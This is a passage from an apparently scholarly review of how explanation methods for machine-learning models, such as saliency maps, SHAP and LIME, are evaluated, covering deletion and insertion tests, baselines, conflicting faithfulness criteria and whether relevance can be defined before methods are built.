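Insertion rankings were much more stable across baselines for the ResNet-50. To find out why, Picard and colleagues measured how unusual each picture was for the network, using its distance to the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from pictures far outside the usual range. Insertion starts from such a picture, so the methods that do well are those that quickly restore something the network recognises, whichever baseline they start from. Most of the deletion score, by contrast, came from fairly normal pictures. The rankings also shifted for a vision transformer, a newer type of network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches, and even insertion was somewhat unstable there.

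Blücher and colleagues proposed insertion minus deletion in 2024 as a more stable measure, and it was more stable in their experiments with six methods. Picard and colleagues tried it with 12 methods and 10 baselines and found that the rankings still changed. They suspect that the earlier experiments left out baselines that remove information thoroughly.

The baselines that Picard and colleagues tested either removed information or kept the images close to normal, but not both. For some baselines, the network confidently assigned a class to an image that contained only the baseline, so they didn't count as empty. Picard and colleagues propose computing a baseline for each network, an image that produces zero activity just before the final layer. This improves the trade-off, but the result still depends on the choice of baseline, because the test measures the effect of one particular replacement.

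They advise against using a generative model to fill the gap because it may restore what the test removed, like the inpainting model that always added a car. If a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them and the generative model paints the snow back in, the score stays high and a correct map looks wrong.

### Comparisons in 2026

The scores from 2015 and 2019 are now mainly of historical interest, because they concern networks that few people still use and include none of the methods designed for vision transformers. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of current practice. It compares methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, reports many scores, and averages each one over three baselines: black, the mean colour and a blurred copy of the image.

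AHA, the method Schinagl and colleagues propose, goes further than the 2019 one. They train a separate network to produce maps, using an approximation of the deletion and insertion scores themselves as the training objective. Ordinary training can't optimise these scores, because a small change in a region's relevance either leaves the ranking unchanged or changes it abruptly. They therefore use a soft ranking, in which a region can belong partly to the top k. Once trained, AHA produces a map in 0.016 seconds, and a few extra training steps on the same picture can refine the map.

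These are some of their results for a transformer called ViT-B/16, explaining the class it predicted:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Average drop (lower is better) | Confidence increased (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.286 | 0.498 | 84.3% | 4.4% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.186 | 0.554 | 22.9% | 33.4% |
| ViT-CX | 0.175 | 0.571 | 12.5% | 43.5% |
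| MDA | 0.156 | 0.611 | 48.7% | 13.3% |
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 11.2% | 45.6% |
| AHA | 0.138 | 0.611 | 15.9% | 36.8% |
| AHA, refined in three steps | 0.122 | 0.649 | 12.5% | 42.3% |

The last two columns come from a different test, which multiplies each pixel by its relevance, scaled between 0 and 1. "Average drop" is how much the network's confidence falls as a result, and the final column is the share of pictures for which it rises.

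Refined AHA leads on deletion and insertion, the scores it was trained on, while TIS, which removes patches and measures the output, leads on the other two. MDA searches for the best order of patches separately for each picture, using the evaluation scores as its target. It does well on deletion and insertion, but only Grad-CAM does worse in the multiplication test. This isn't necessarily a fault in MDA, since the multiplication test depends on the size of the patch scores as well as their order. But it shows that the same method can rank near the top or near the bottom depending on the test.

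Deletion and insertion also rank the methods differently here, as they did for g. On ViT-B/32, a transformer with larger patches, AHA has the lowest deletion score of the nine methods without refinement, at 0.147 against 0.170 for TIS. On insertion it comes fourth, with 0.565 against 0.609.

Schinagl and colleagues warn that optimising the scores over individual pixels could teach AHA to exploit fine patterns that happen to confuse the network, so they rank whole regions during training, vary the grid at random and penalise isolated peaks. These precautions are sensible, but they would be unnecessary if a better score always meant a better explanation. The researchers agree that deletion and insertion are only proxies and that the choice of baseline affects them. To check for artefacts of the training objective, they also report results for ROAD and for agreement with the outlines of objects,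 and AHA does well on both. However, an accurate explanation may not match an object's outline, because a network may recognise a boat by the water around it.

Klotz and colleagues cite a review of about 200 remote sensing studies, only 16 of which evaluated their explanations numerically. Their own study covers ten scores, including measures of how stable a map is and whether it changes when the network's weights change. These two kinds proved more reliable than the deletion-type scores, though neither measures whether the highlighted pixels matter to the decision. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that evaluations on the same benchmarks have produced incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful. It proposes a ten-item checklist so that researchers at least state their assumptions, such as the baseline and how they perturb the input.

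## Can numerical comparisons decide which criterion to adopt?

Any numerical test that ranks relevance maps already assumes a view of what relevance is. Deletion, for example, assumes that features are relevant if removing them changes the output, while insertion assumes that they are relevant if keeping them preserves it. A high score therefore shows only that a map is good according to the view the test assumes, so using the score to justify that view is circular.

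Numerical comparisons sometimes directly assume the criterion they are meant to support. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists a faithfulness test that only checks for completeness. Methods that satisfy this axiom pass automatically, and other methods score lower. The test therefore gives no reason to accept completeness to someone who doubts that relevance scores should add up to a particular total.

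### Grading, refuting and choosing

Circularity is harmless when people have already agreed on a problem and only want to know which method solves it best. Macdonald and colleagues were therefore right to evaluate their solver by distortion.

A comparison can also refute a claim about a method, because the claim supplies the standard. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) tested SHAP and LIME on models that predict house prices and wine quality. On average, 26% to 33% of the features that had received almost no relevance still changed the prediction or the explanation by more than a set tolerance when shifted. For LIME, in 33% of cases for houses and 69% for wine, the ratio of the two top-ranked features' scores did not match the ratio of the effects of shifting them.

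If the shifts stayed within LIME's neighbourhood, these results are evidence against LIME, because its linear model is supposed to imitate the original model near the input. They are weaker evidence against SHAP, although its failure rates were similar or higher. A Shapley value is a feature's share of the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, and it was not derived to predict the effect of a small shift. Spieker and colleagues caution that a violation doesn't necessarily mean that the explanation method has failed.

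Choosing between criteria is harder, because there is no agreed problem or claim to judge them against. Suppose one map scores better on insertion and another scores better on deletion. To choose insertion, we need a reason to care more about what preserves the model's score than about what destroys it. With that reason, we could have chosen insertion without running either test. A third test to decide between them would need its own standard.

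### Three maps that each win a test

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes eight existing tests in a common form. Each test specifies which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response from the model counts in the map's favour, and how to combine the results into one number. Pixel-flipping, for example, differs from a test that removes the top features all at once only in which altered inputs it uses.

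They prove that such tests can conflict with a function of four features. Its score is 20 when all four are present. Removing feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1. With only two features left, the score is 1 for features 1 and 2, 7 for features 2 and 3, 6 for features 3 and 4, and 5 for features 1 and 4. With one feature or none, it is 0. Here are three maps of the same decision:

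| Relevance of features 1 to 4 | Error in forecasting single removals (lower is better) | Score lost if only the top two stay (lower is better) | Score lost if the top two go (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The forecasting error is the average squared difference between a feature's relevance and the drop in score when that feature is removed. The map 12, 3, 2, 1 has a forecasting error of zero, yet its top two features are almost no use by themselves. Each map does better on one test, and none of the numbers involve noise or approximation.

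Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. An explanation is faithful if its claim about the model is true, but a list of scores doesn't specify that claim. It could be a prediction of what happens when features change, or a claim that the top features suffice. They deny both that the tests are imperfect measurements of one quantity and that the tests' designers disagree about what accuracy is.

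The example supports their first denial very well. The second depends partly on which comparisons their framework allows. Each comparison may use only the model's scores for the original and the altered input, so anyone working within the framework has already accepted those scores as the standard. The framework excludes tests that retrain the model, as Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge. It also excludes Haufe and colleagues' requirement that a relevant feature be associated with the real outcome, which raises a dispute over what a map should accurately describe.

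### Letting the purpose choose

They advise asking what people will use the explanation to assert, and justifying each of the three choices by that use. They apply this advice to a real case, the notice that United States law requires when a lender refuses credit, which must state the principal reasons. In 2022, researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to select these reasons, and the bank later applied for a patent. The procedure groups related features into factors, uses Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile among the factors, and names those with the largest shares.

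Shanklin and colleagues constructed a faithfulness test in which the notices that score best are exactly those the bank's procedure selects. They wanted to expose the choices behind the procedure, but the result also shows that winning a test means little, because the bank's procedure would have had a perfect record if the bank had published this test first.

The legal setting helps with the choice of reference profile. The notice has to explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and it should show applicants where they fell short. One example in official guidance compares the applicant with others at or slightly above the passing score. These points favour a reference profile close to the boundary between refusal and approval. The bank's procedure allows such a profile, but its illustration uses one at the favourable 75th percentile of every predictor.

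The setting is less helpful when factors interact. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 to each of the interacting factors, so a notice that lists the top two factors names late payments and inquiries. But if the credit-use entry is wrong, correcting it alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either named factor. The notice gives the applicant no reason to check that entry.

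Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone doesn't solve the problem. The top two would be credit history and credit use, but correcting both lowers the score by only 4, because the second correction adds nothing. Correcting late payments and inquiries lowers it by 5.5. Correcting late payments and either credit history or credit use lowers it by 7, the most of any pair.

If the notice is meant to name the two corrections that together help most, this comparison shows which criterion to adopt. But we can't infer that purpose from the numbers 4, 5.5 and 7. Dividing joint effects avoids counting the same effect in full for several factors, so Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open.

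### How often explanations disagree in practice

Constructed functions could exaggerate the disagreement between explanation methods, but Krishna and colleagues found that popular methods often disagreed on real data too. Their 2022 paper, *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, brought the problem to wide attention. They also found that practitioners mostly resolved the conflicts with ad hoc rules.

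*GRANITE* (2026) attributes disagreement between explanations of the same model to the choice of how to replace absent features and the choice of how to treat interactions. It looks for regions of the data where these choices make no difference. In those regions, users can postpone choosing between the compared methods, although the methods may still share a fault.

Explanations can also disagree because the models differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) makes 93,510 comparisons, across 20 datasets, between SHAP explanations of different models that make the same prediction. In 76.8% of these comparisons, at least one of the top three features differed, and in 8.0% none of the three matched. For example, an auditor might find an applicant's sex among the top three features for one model but not for the other. Both explanations could be correct, because two models can reach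 the same prediction by different calculations.

The rate of disagreement depends on how similar the models are and how strictly we compare them. Spieker and colleagues trained 85 models for each dataset and kept those whose error was within 15% of the best. The top features according to SHAP differed in only 10% of the comparisons for the housing dataset, where all 16 models kept belonged to one family, and in 12% for the wine dataset. With LIME, they differed in 3% for housing and less than 1% for wine.

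When SHAP ranked different features first for the two models, Spieker and colleagues checked whether each model was more sensitive to its own top feature than the other model was. The check failed in 76% of cases on the housing data and 66% on the wine data. They suspect that the differences often come from SHAP rather than the models. That may be right, but the check measures sensitivity to small shifts, so it could also fail when SHAP has divided both predictions correctly among the features.

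### Making the test the target

If the goal is to do well on insertion and deletion, we should optimise those scores directly. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) do this in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, and they describe the approach as principled if faithfulness in this sense is desirable. Their method, Ra-NEM, trains a second network to produce maps, as AHA does. For each training picture, it draws a random number k, keeps the k pixels that the map ranks highest, and replaces the rest with black, blur or noise. The second network learns to rank pixels so that the classifier stays confident. Random noise in the ranking and a smooth approximation of the cut-off at k make it possible to train with gradients.

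They tested it on 1,000 ImageNet pictures and four classifiers. These are some of the results for insertion minus deletion, where higher is better:

| Method | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | ViT | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE, which hides random parts of the picture | 0.568 | 0.253 | 0.336 | 0.532 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.397 | 0.332 | 0.456 | 0.313 |
| Ra-NEM | 0.607 | 0.468 | 0.506 | 0.395 |

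This comparison is useful for grading solvers. Ra-NEM came first on three classifiers but only fifth of nine on VGG16, so optimising a score during training doesn't guarantee the best result on new pictures. Møller and colleagues think the main reason is that Ra-NEM predicts each map in a single pass, while most of its rivals work on each picture individually. On VGG16, RISE took over 16 seconds per picture and Ra-NEM took 0.002 seconds.

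The training objective covers less than its name suggests. Møller and colleagues treat deletion as the mirror image of insertion, so their formula for the deletion curve removes the lowest-ranked features first. The usual test removes the top-ranked features first, and for g = (a AND b) OR (c AND d) no ranking was best under both orders. Ra-NEM therefore learns which features are enough to keep the score. That makes it more interesting that Ra-NEM also beat RISE on another test, where on average 17% of a picture had to turn black before ResNet50 changed its answer, compared with 24% for RISE.

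Sometimes no single ranking gives the best set of every size. Suppose keeping feature a gives a score of 0.6 and keeping b and c together gives 1, while b or c without the other adds nothing. The best single feature is a and the best pair is b and c, but a ranking that puts a first cannot have b and c as its top two. Møller and colleagues say that the condition that rules out such cases is unrealistic for many models, but argue that anyone who presents a single map of graded importance makes the same assumption.

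They also report that the ranking of the methods seems stable when the replacement changes. On ConvNeXt, Ra-NEM did rank first whether the replacement was black, blur or noise. But RISE beat Integrated Gradients with all three replacements and lost to it in the main comparison, which uses black for deletion and blur for insertion.

An optimised map that looks wrong may still show correctly what the network relies on. For one picture of a hammer, Ra-NEM highlighted the shaft and the outline of the head but left out most of the head itself. Møller and colleagues take this to mean that the network doesn't need the rest. The network may indeed recognise hammers by their outlines, but the solver may also have found pixels that work only with a particular filler.

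We can check for the filler problem by keeping the same pixels and replacing the rest with a filler not used in training. Existing results are somewhat reassuring, since versions of Ra-NEM trained with only one kind of filler scored between 0.450 and 0.465 on ConvNeXt, compared with 0.468 for the version trained with all three.

If the map passes such checks but looks wrong to a viewer, it is still correct by the chosen criterion, but the viewer has a good reason to ask whether that criterion is the right one. Perhaps the viewer wanted to know everything the network responded to, which a small sufficient set doesn't show.

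### Planting the answer

One proposed solution is to create data for which researchers know the right map in advance. In *Evaluating saliency methods on artificial data with different background types*, Budding, Eitel and colleagues (2021) trained networks to detect artificial lesions. Half of the images had no lesions and half had two small round ones, over a background of either computer-generated noise or real brain scans. They trained the networks on 42,000 images, and the networks correctly classified 98% of new noise images and 94% of new brain images. They then compared 200 maps for each background with the known positions of the lesions.

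The plain gradient did relatively well on both backgrounds. LRP with the basic rule did well on brain scans but less well on noise, and PatternNet, a relative of PatternAttribution, did better on noise. Several methods largely reproduced the background. A method that worked on other pictures may therefore fail to locate lesions.

The experimenters know where they put the lesions, but not necessarily what the network used. Each positive image contains two lesions, and one is enough to tell the classes apart. If the network needs only one, a map that highlights a single lesion is correct under the "keep" reading of relevance but misses half of the planted answer. The network may also compare a dark spot with the tissue around it, much as a model uses a suppressor variable. Scoring against the planted lesions then counts highlighting that tissue as a mistake.

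Tjoa and Guan, in *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, face the same difficulty with drawings of cells in ten classes. Their planted maps give 0.9 to the features that distinguish a class, 0.4 to the rest of the cell and 0 to the background. One class is a plain round cell, and another is a round cell with a bar across it. The missing bar distinguishes the plain cell, but its planted map gives the high value to the border and the low value to the empty interior. Tjoa and Guan admit that these maps depend on human judgment and may have no unique definition.

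With photographs, researchers can control less precisely where the relevant evidence lies. In *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) arrange four pictures in a square mosaic, two from the target class and two from other classes. They measure the share of positive relevance that falls on the two target pictures, which they call precision. Spreading relevance at random gives a precision of about 0.5.

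This assumes that evidence for a class lies mostly in pictures of that class. That is reasonable for cats and sports cars, but not for two similar breeds of mountain dog, where the scores fell towards chance. Fresz and colleagues point out that a method could also achieve a perfect score by giving all its relevance to one pixel in a target picture, although such a map would give the user almost no information.

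### More tests, and tests of the tests

Although several imperfect tests together may be more trustworthy than one, the winner depends on how many tests of each kind are included, so whoever chooses the tests is deciding how much each reading of relevance should count. For the four-feature function, if we rank the three maps on each of the three tests and add up the ranks, the map 2, 4, 3, 1 comes first and the map 12, 3, 2, 1 comes last. If we add pixel-flipping with a baseline of 0, all three maps tie. If we also add the correlation between each feature's relevance and its effect when removed, 12, 3, 2, 1 comes first.

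Measures also conflict in real tests. Fresz and colleagues found that no method did well on all of theirs. B-cos, a type of network with built-in relevance maps, had high precision. But its specificity (the share of relevance on non-target pictures that is negative) was close to 0, because it rarely assigns negative relevance.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) applied reliability checks from psychology to the metrics themselves. It found that researchers calculate supposedly identical metrics in different ways, that these differences can change the results significantly, and that the resulting rankings of methods can be untrustworthy. Fresz and colleagues applied one such check to their mosaics, using a statistic that is 1 if every mosaic ranks the methods in the same order and about 0 if the orders are random. For precision on ResNet50, the statistic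 was 0.88 for mosaics of cats and cars and 0.71 for mosaics from all of ImageNet. For VGG11, it stayed below 0.6.

*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023) introduces MetaQuantus, which checks whether each test's result stays nearly the same under slight noise and changes under severe disruption. This can expose a test that is too erratic to use.

A test that scores relevance maps can pass two checks without measuring relevance: slight noise barely changes its score, and replacing a map with random values lowers the score a lot. For example, a test that measures how much relevance falls in the middle of the picture could pass both checks when the object is centred. Deletion and insertion could also pass both and still disagree with each other. To apply the checks, researchers have to decide which changes should matter to an explanation. That is easy for random noise, but harder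 for changes such as recoding black as 1 instead of 0.

### Giving people a task

Measuring what people can do with a map seems to avoid these problems, because their performance can be scored without defining relevance. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviews such experiments for saliency maps and separates two kinds of task. In one, people make a decision about the picture, such as whether it shows a tumour. In the other, they answer a question about the AI, such as which class it will choose or whether it is biased. According to the review, results from the two kinds can diverge.

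Suppose a network detects tumours by a pen mark that staff make on suspicious scans. A correct relevance map highlights the mark, which helps an inspector find the fault but doesn't help a doctor find the tumour. A map that wrongly highlights the tumour helps the doctor but misleads the inspector. Which map scores better depends on the task, so an experimenter who chooses the task in effect chooses the criterion.

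The LIME experiments tested people's judgments about the AI, and crowd workers became good at picking the better classifier. Tjoa and Guan describe a less encouraging experiment with captions inside photographs, where researchers knew whether the network relied on the caption or the rest of the image. Heatmaps helped people only marginally and sometimes misled them. Fresz and colleagues add that users tend to overestimate how well they understand a model, which is a reason to record what people get right rather than how well informed they feel.

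Even well-measured success supports a criterion only if we assume that people succeeded because the scores were correct. A coarse map may help more than an exact one because it is easier to read. To separate the effects of correctness and readability, researchers would have to present different scores in the same format and include maps of equal visual quality that are unrelated to the model.

### The best case for comparisons

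Comparisons can still count for or against a definition if the outcome they measure has a meaning independent of that definition. In tests by Bilodeau and colleagues, SHAP and Integrated Gradients almost always did about as well as guessing when used to infer how a network responds to changes in a feature. Repeated failures of this kind don't refute Shapley's theorem, but they are a good reason not to define relevance by completeness when the explanation is for people who want to know what to change.

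Success on practical tasks can also support a criterion. Like relevance, an ability can't be observed directly, and psychologists trust a test of it more if its scores predict how people perform elsewhere. Researchers could similarly fix a criterion in advance, use it to compute relevance maps, and test whether people who act on the maps do better at many different tasks. They could measure whether a repaired network is more accurate on new data, whether applicants who follow the advice get their loans, or whether laboratory work confirms the genes that a map highlighted. Scoring these outcomes requires no definition of relevance, so if one criterion consistently led to better results, it would be hard to dismiss that evidence as circular.

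The little evidence of this kind so far favors different criteria for different jobs. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, marginal Shapley values suited the loan applicants, while conditional values suited the search for genes with a sparse model. A comparison could show which values to use for each job, but anyone who wanted a single criterion for both would still have to decide how much a borrower's question matters relative to a biologist's.

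## Must a precise definition come before new methods?

If different jobs need different criteria, researchers could settle on the job and the criterion before they design a method. Haufe and colleagues want the field to work in this order. They describe the present practice as algorithm-first, meaning that researchers invent an algorithm and then demonstrate its usefulness on datasets and models they selected themselves. The algorithm's apparent abilities may be coincidental, because its inventors also chose which experiments to report.

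The process they propose has six steps:

1. Find out what information users and other affected people need.
2. Turn these needs into formal problems and requirements.
3. Design methods that solve the problems.
4. Analyse mathematically whether the methods meet the requirements.
5. Test the methods on data with known correct explanations.
6. Improve other qualities, such as robustness.

The first two steps would produce several problems to solve. A regulator may ask whether an applicant's sex unduly affects a hiring model. A doctor may ask whether a clinical model relies on features with no biological relevance. A developer who wants to remove unused features may ask which ones the model uses. Haufe and colleagues say no current method can answer all three.

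A formal problem can also turn out to be unsolvable with the available data, which is useful to know early. Haufe and colleagues cite Karimi and colleagues, who studied how to advise people who want a different decision from a model. Karimi's group defined the best advice as the smallest intervention that produces the desired output, given a causal model of how the inputs affect one another (a higher salary may also increase savings, for instance). They proved that finding this intervention generally requires perfect knowledge of the causal model, which observational data can't provide, and designed algorithms for people with only partial knowledge.

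Because nobody can check step 2 formally, Haufe and colleagues suggest that teams from several disciplines work on the first two steps together and seek consensus. The suggestion sounds sensible, but each of their examples covers only some of the six steps, and nobody has yet shown that the whole process leads to better explanations.

### Definitions for people

Moshkovitz and colleagues also think the field has worked in the wrong order, but they are less strict about what should come first. They accept a problem statement that isn't purely mathematical, as long as it specifies what the explanation is about and whom it is for. Researchers may start from an application or a desired property, provided that the definition, the tests and the intended use eventually fit together. They don't call for a pause in developing methods, and they don't criticize research that studies the inner workings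 of models for scientific understanding.

Moshkovitz and colleagues give the example of a saliency map that correctly highlights a breast lesion. The map is of little use if the radiologist had already found the lesion and it gives no information about risk factors or what to do next. They would test whether explanations help people with a particular task, such as finding faults in a model. They would accept an automated score as a substitute only after showing that it predicts performance on that task.

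Haufe and colleagues have less confidence in experiments with people. They cite studies that found no correlation between having explanations and how well people and AI performed together, and one in which people accepted the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. These results are still informative, because an explanation that doesn't help with a task has failed at that task, even if its scores are correct. But we can't tell from the experiments alone whether wrong scores or human habits caused the failure. For that, researchers also need a criterion for correct scores.

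### What researchers publish and what practitioners do

Moshkovitz and colleagues support their position with their review of 617 papers, in which the language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper. (They give the years as 2023 and 2024, but the results for one of the three conferences, ICLR, are from 2024 and 2025.) The main results were:

| What the paper claims to contain | Share of papers |
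|---|---|
| a new method as its main contribution | 77% |
| experiments on faithfulness | 56% |
| a formal definition | 11% |
| a study with users | 11% |

They checked 25 randomly chosen paper-question pairs by hand and agreed with the language model on 22 (88%). This is a small sample of more than 12,000 answers, and it provides almost no information about the model's accuracy on any single question. If the model was wrong about definitions 12% of the time, both for papers that had one and for papers that didn't, it would have found definitions in 12% of the papers even if there were none. If all its errors were missed definitions, the true share would be about 23%, which is still a minority.

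The wording of the questions matters more. The language model had to decide whether a paper claimed to define what interpretability or explainability entails, so a paper that precisely defined one narrower problem might not count. The 11% may therefore understate how many researchers state a clear objective. The question about new methods offered analysing existing methods as the only alternative, so papers whose main contribution was a definition had no category.

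Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 43 people and excluded nine who had used only models that are interpretable by design. Of the remaining 34, about 71% worked in academia. Fifteen of the 34 (44.1%) said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. The same number said explanations had helped them significantly, eleven (32.4%) said moderately, and one reported no help.

The survey is weak evidence that explanations help. Even for a random sample of this size, the margin of error on 44.1% would be about 17 percentage points either way. This sample wasn't random, and Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part. They also cite earlier work in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstood.

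It is better evidence of careless use, which people have little reason to exaggerate. Eight of the 34 either had not evaluated whether their explanations were correct or had assumed they were because they matched expectations. When asked why they chose a method, 52.9% said it was easy to implement or well documented, 47.1% said it was popular, and 29.4% mentioned rigorous research.

People can benefit from an explanation they can't check if they can check what it leads to. For example, a doubtful relevance map can still lead an engineer to a real fault. But 58.8% of the respondents wanted explanations to enhance trust, and a wrong map can enhance trust as much as a correct one.

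### The case for building methods first

Deep learning is the best precedent for developing methods before foundations. Researchers found effective network designs and training procedures before anyone had a theory of why they worked, and the theory is still incomplete. If they had waited for it, useful image classifiers might have arrived much later. Explanation methods could develop the same way. Researchers would try many ideas, drop the bad ones, and later find the principle behind those that worked.

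Quick empirical work can also help people now. A hospital that already uses a diagnostic model needs a way to look for the model's faults, and foundational research may take years to produce one. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge this advantage. They also consider the objection that many existing methods are so misleading that building a theory around them would take time better spent on new ideas.

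An early definition may also set the wrong goal, because people sometimes discover what they want from an explanation only when they see a method fail to provide it. The rate-distortion definition leaves out evidence against a decision, and the statistical association property, as Haufe and colleagues word it, rules out marking two genes that are informative only together. If journals had required every method to satisfy one of these criteria, researchers would have had little reason to develop methods that show what that criterion leaves out.

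Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, because predictions measurably improved. Explanation research has no comparable signal, so trying many methods may only add to the confusion. They list a counterpart to ImageNet, the image collection on which researchers compared classifiers, among the field's open problems. Another faithfulness score wouldn't be enough, because using such scores to choose a criterion is circular.

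The comparison with deep learning also fails to separate a theory of why a method works from a definition of success. ImageNet researchers lacked the theory, but they had an exact definition of success, the share of new pictures that a network labelled correctly. Haufe and colleagues and Moshkovitz and colleagues mainly ask for such a definition, so the example of deep learning supports their view that a definition should come before new methods better than it first seems to.

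Some explanation tasks have a measurable outcome. For example, crowd workers used LIME to pick the better of two text classifiers, and whether they chose correctly did not depend on how anyone defined relevance. For tasks like this, researchers can try methods before defining relevance and keep those that work. This is much harder when nobody learns whether an explanation was right, as may happen when a bank tells an applicant why it refused a loan.

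At least once in this field, a method came first and the theory meant to justify it failed. Layer-wise relevance propagation had working rules before deep Taylor decomposition was supposed to justify them, and Sixt and Landgraf later proved that the theory could justify any scores. One case doesn't show that later theories always fail, but people had been using the rules for years before that proof.

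Researchers can fix the wrong target even without a formal definition. LIME's users, for example, fix a target when they set the width of its neighbourhood. When a definition is written down, others can look for counterexamples, such as the two genes, and propose a better one. The risk of fixing the wrong target is therefore a good reason not to make a single definition compulsory, but it is a weak argument against stating one.

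### Can anyone define an explanation?

Naik and Turán (2020), in *Explanation from Specification*, suspect that notions such as interpretability are inherently ambiguous, so that defining them formally is "not necessary and perhaps not even possible". They would instead ask users what kind of explanation they want, and the algorithm designer would then have to provide it or argue that this can't be done.

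They borrow this idea from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who held that an explanation answers a question of the form "why this rather than the alternatives?" The context determines what kind of reason counts as an answer. One person may be asking for a cause, another for a purpose or a justification. For networks that classify molecules, Naik and Turán suggest that users could specify the explanations they want in a query language that chemists already use to describe molecular properties.

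They admit that this leaves part of the problem to the user. It also still requires precise definitions, because the designer has to know exactly what to provide, but it replaces one general definition with many local ones. "Relevant" may be hopelessly ambiguous, but it is clear what it means for certain pixels to preserve a decision in 95% of cases when a particular kind of noise replaces the others.

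A general definition can be precise and still fail to capture what matters. Wolf, Galanti and Hazan (2019), in *A Formal Approach to Explainability*, treat an explanation as a function of the model's input and output. They call it valid if the output can be recovered from the explanation with little error, and complete if nothing in the input that is independent of the explanation reveals the output. For models with two possible outputs, they prove that a valid explanation is also complete, within certain error limits.

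Yet the output passes both tests as an explanation of itself. If a network answers "broccoli" and the explanation is just "broccoli", we can recover the answer perfectly but learn nothing about the reason for it. The two definitions are exact but leave out most of what a user wants. Wolf and colleagues hope that explanations will also be understandable to people, but say that this can't be formalised.

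Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, say that no one can strictly prove that a definition captures what people mean, because the everyday concept isn't formal. But two kinds of argument come close. One is to show that different attempts at a definition are equivalent. In the 1930s, for example, several very different definitions of what can be computed all picked out the same functions, which persuaded people that they had found the right concept. The other is to list properties that any acceptable definition must have and prove that only one definition has them all.

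Neither argument has worked for relevance so far. Bordt and colleagues point out that feature attribution methods diverge, and infer that they can't all formalise the same concept. Divergence alone doesn't show this, since the methods may be poor approximations of the same quantity. But the change, keep and share readings give different scores even for a small Boolean function, where we can calculate the scores exactly. As for the other argument, Shapley's axioms determine a unique set of scores only after someone has chosen a value function.

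Bordt and colleagues also distinguish a method's formula from its interpretation, by which they mean a clear connection between the formula and a question people have. They think LIME and SHAP lack this connection, although both have formulas, as any statistic does. Counterfactual explanations have such a connection, because they show what would need to change to get a different prediction.

Even a clear interpretation doesn't prevent misuse. Scientists often read a p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis (usually that there is no effect) is true. It is actually the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true. Scientists make this mistake even though statisticians defined p-values precisely long ago, so better definitions of relevance probably won't be enough to stop people from misreading relevance maps.

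### Several definitions, each with its own question

If no single definition can cover everything that people call relevance, researchers can use several and state which question each one addresses. Haufe and colleagues insist on formal problems but still expect many notions of a correct explanation. Elisha and colleagues begin to apply this approach to saliency maps. They sort questions by whether they include an alternative ("Why husky and not shih-tzu?") and whether they concern a single class or a group such as dogs, and they propose four new scores to cover what existing tests miss.

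One test of a map for "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" blacks out the 10% of image pixels that the map ranks highest, then 20%, and so on up to 90%. At each stage, the test subtracts the network's probability for "husky" from its probability for "shih-tzu". The score is high if the removed pixels favoured husky over shih-tzu. An ordinary deletion test would record only the fall in the probability of "husky", even if the probability of "shih-tzu" fell just as much.

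Specifying the alternative class removes one ambiguity but leaves others. The test still measures relevance by removing pixels, so it doesn't show whether the highlighted pixels alone would be enough to keep husky ranked above shih-tzu. Someone who wants to know that also has to specify that relevance means sufficiency.

Checklists are a way of getting researchers to state such choices. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* maintains that every attribution method makes assumptions, and its ten items ask researchers to report:

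- the model and the exact output they are explaining, what counts as a feature, and the baseline
- how they treat absent features, how they choose paths or samples, which axioms hold, and how accurate the approximation is
- the results of sanity checks, measures of faithfulness and stability, and known weaknesses that apply

A researcher could complete all ten items without saying who needs the explanation or why. The five-point checklist by Moshkovitz and colleagues covers this better. A paper meets its criteria if it has a precise objective based on the intended use, makes claims that an experiment could refute, tests faithfulness in a way that fits the objective, describes a real application, and evaluates the method with people in the intended setting. Moshkovitz and colleagues concede that perhaps no single paper meets all five.

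Two well-known papers have nearly opposite strengths. Macdonald and colleagues defined relevance in 2019 and tested their method against the definition, but they didn't test whether their relevance maps helped anyone. Ribeiro and colleagues let the user choose what LIME's weights measure, but they tested whether its explanations helped people choose a classifier. Which paper a rule would favour depends on whether it requires a definition or evidence of usefulness first.

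Allowing several definitions is also risky, because any algorithm's output is the correct answer to some question. LIME's weights, for example, describe the linear model that fits best in a neighbourhood of a given width, but few people have wanted to know that. If researchers may choose the question after they see the results, no method can fail. So the question should come from somebody who needs the answer, and researchers should state it before they compare methods.

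### Why researchers keep announcing the first definition

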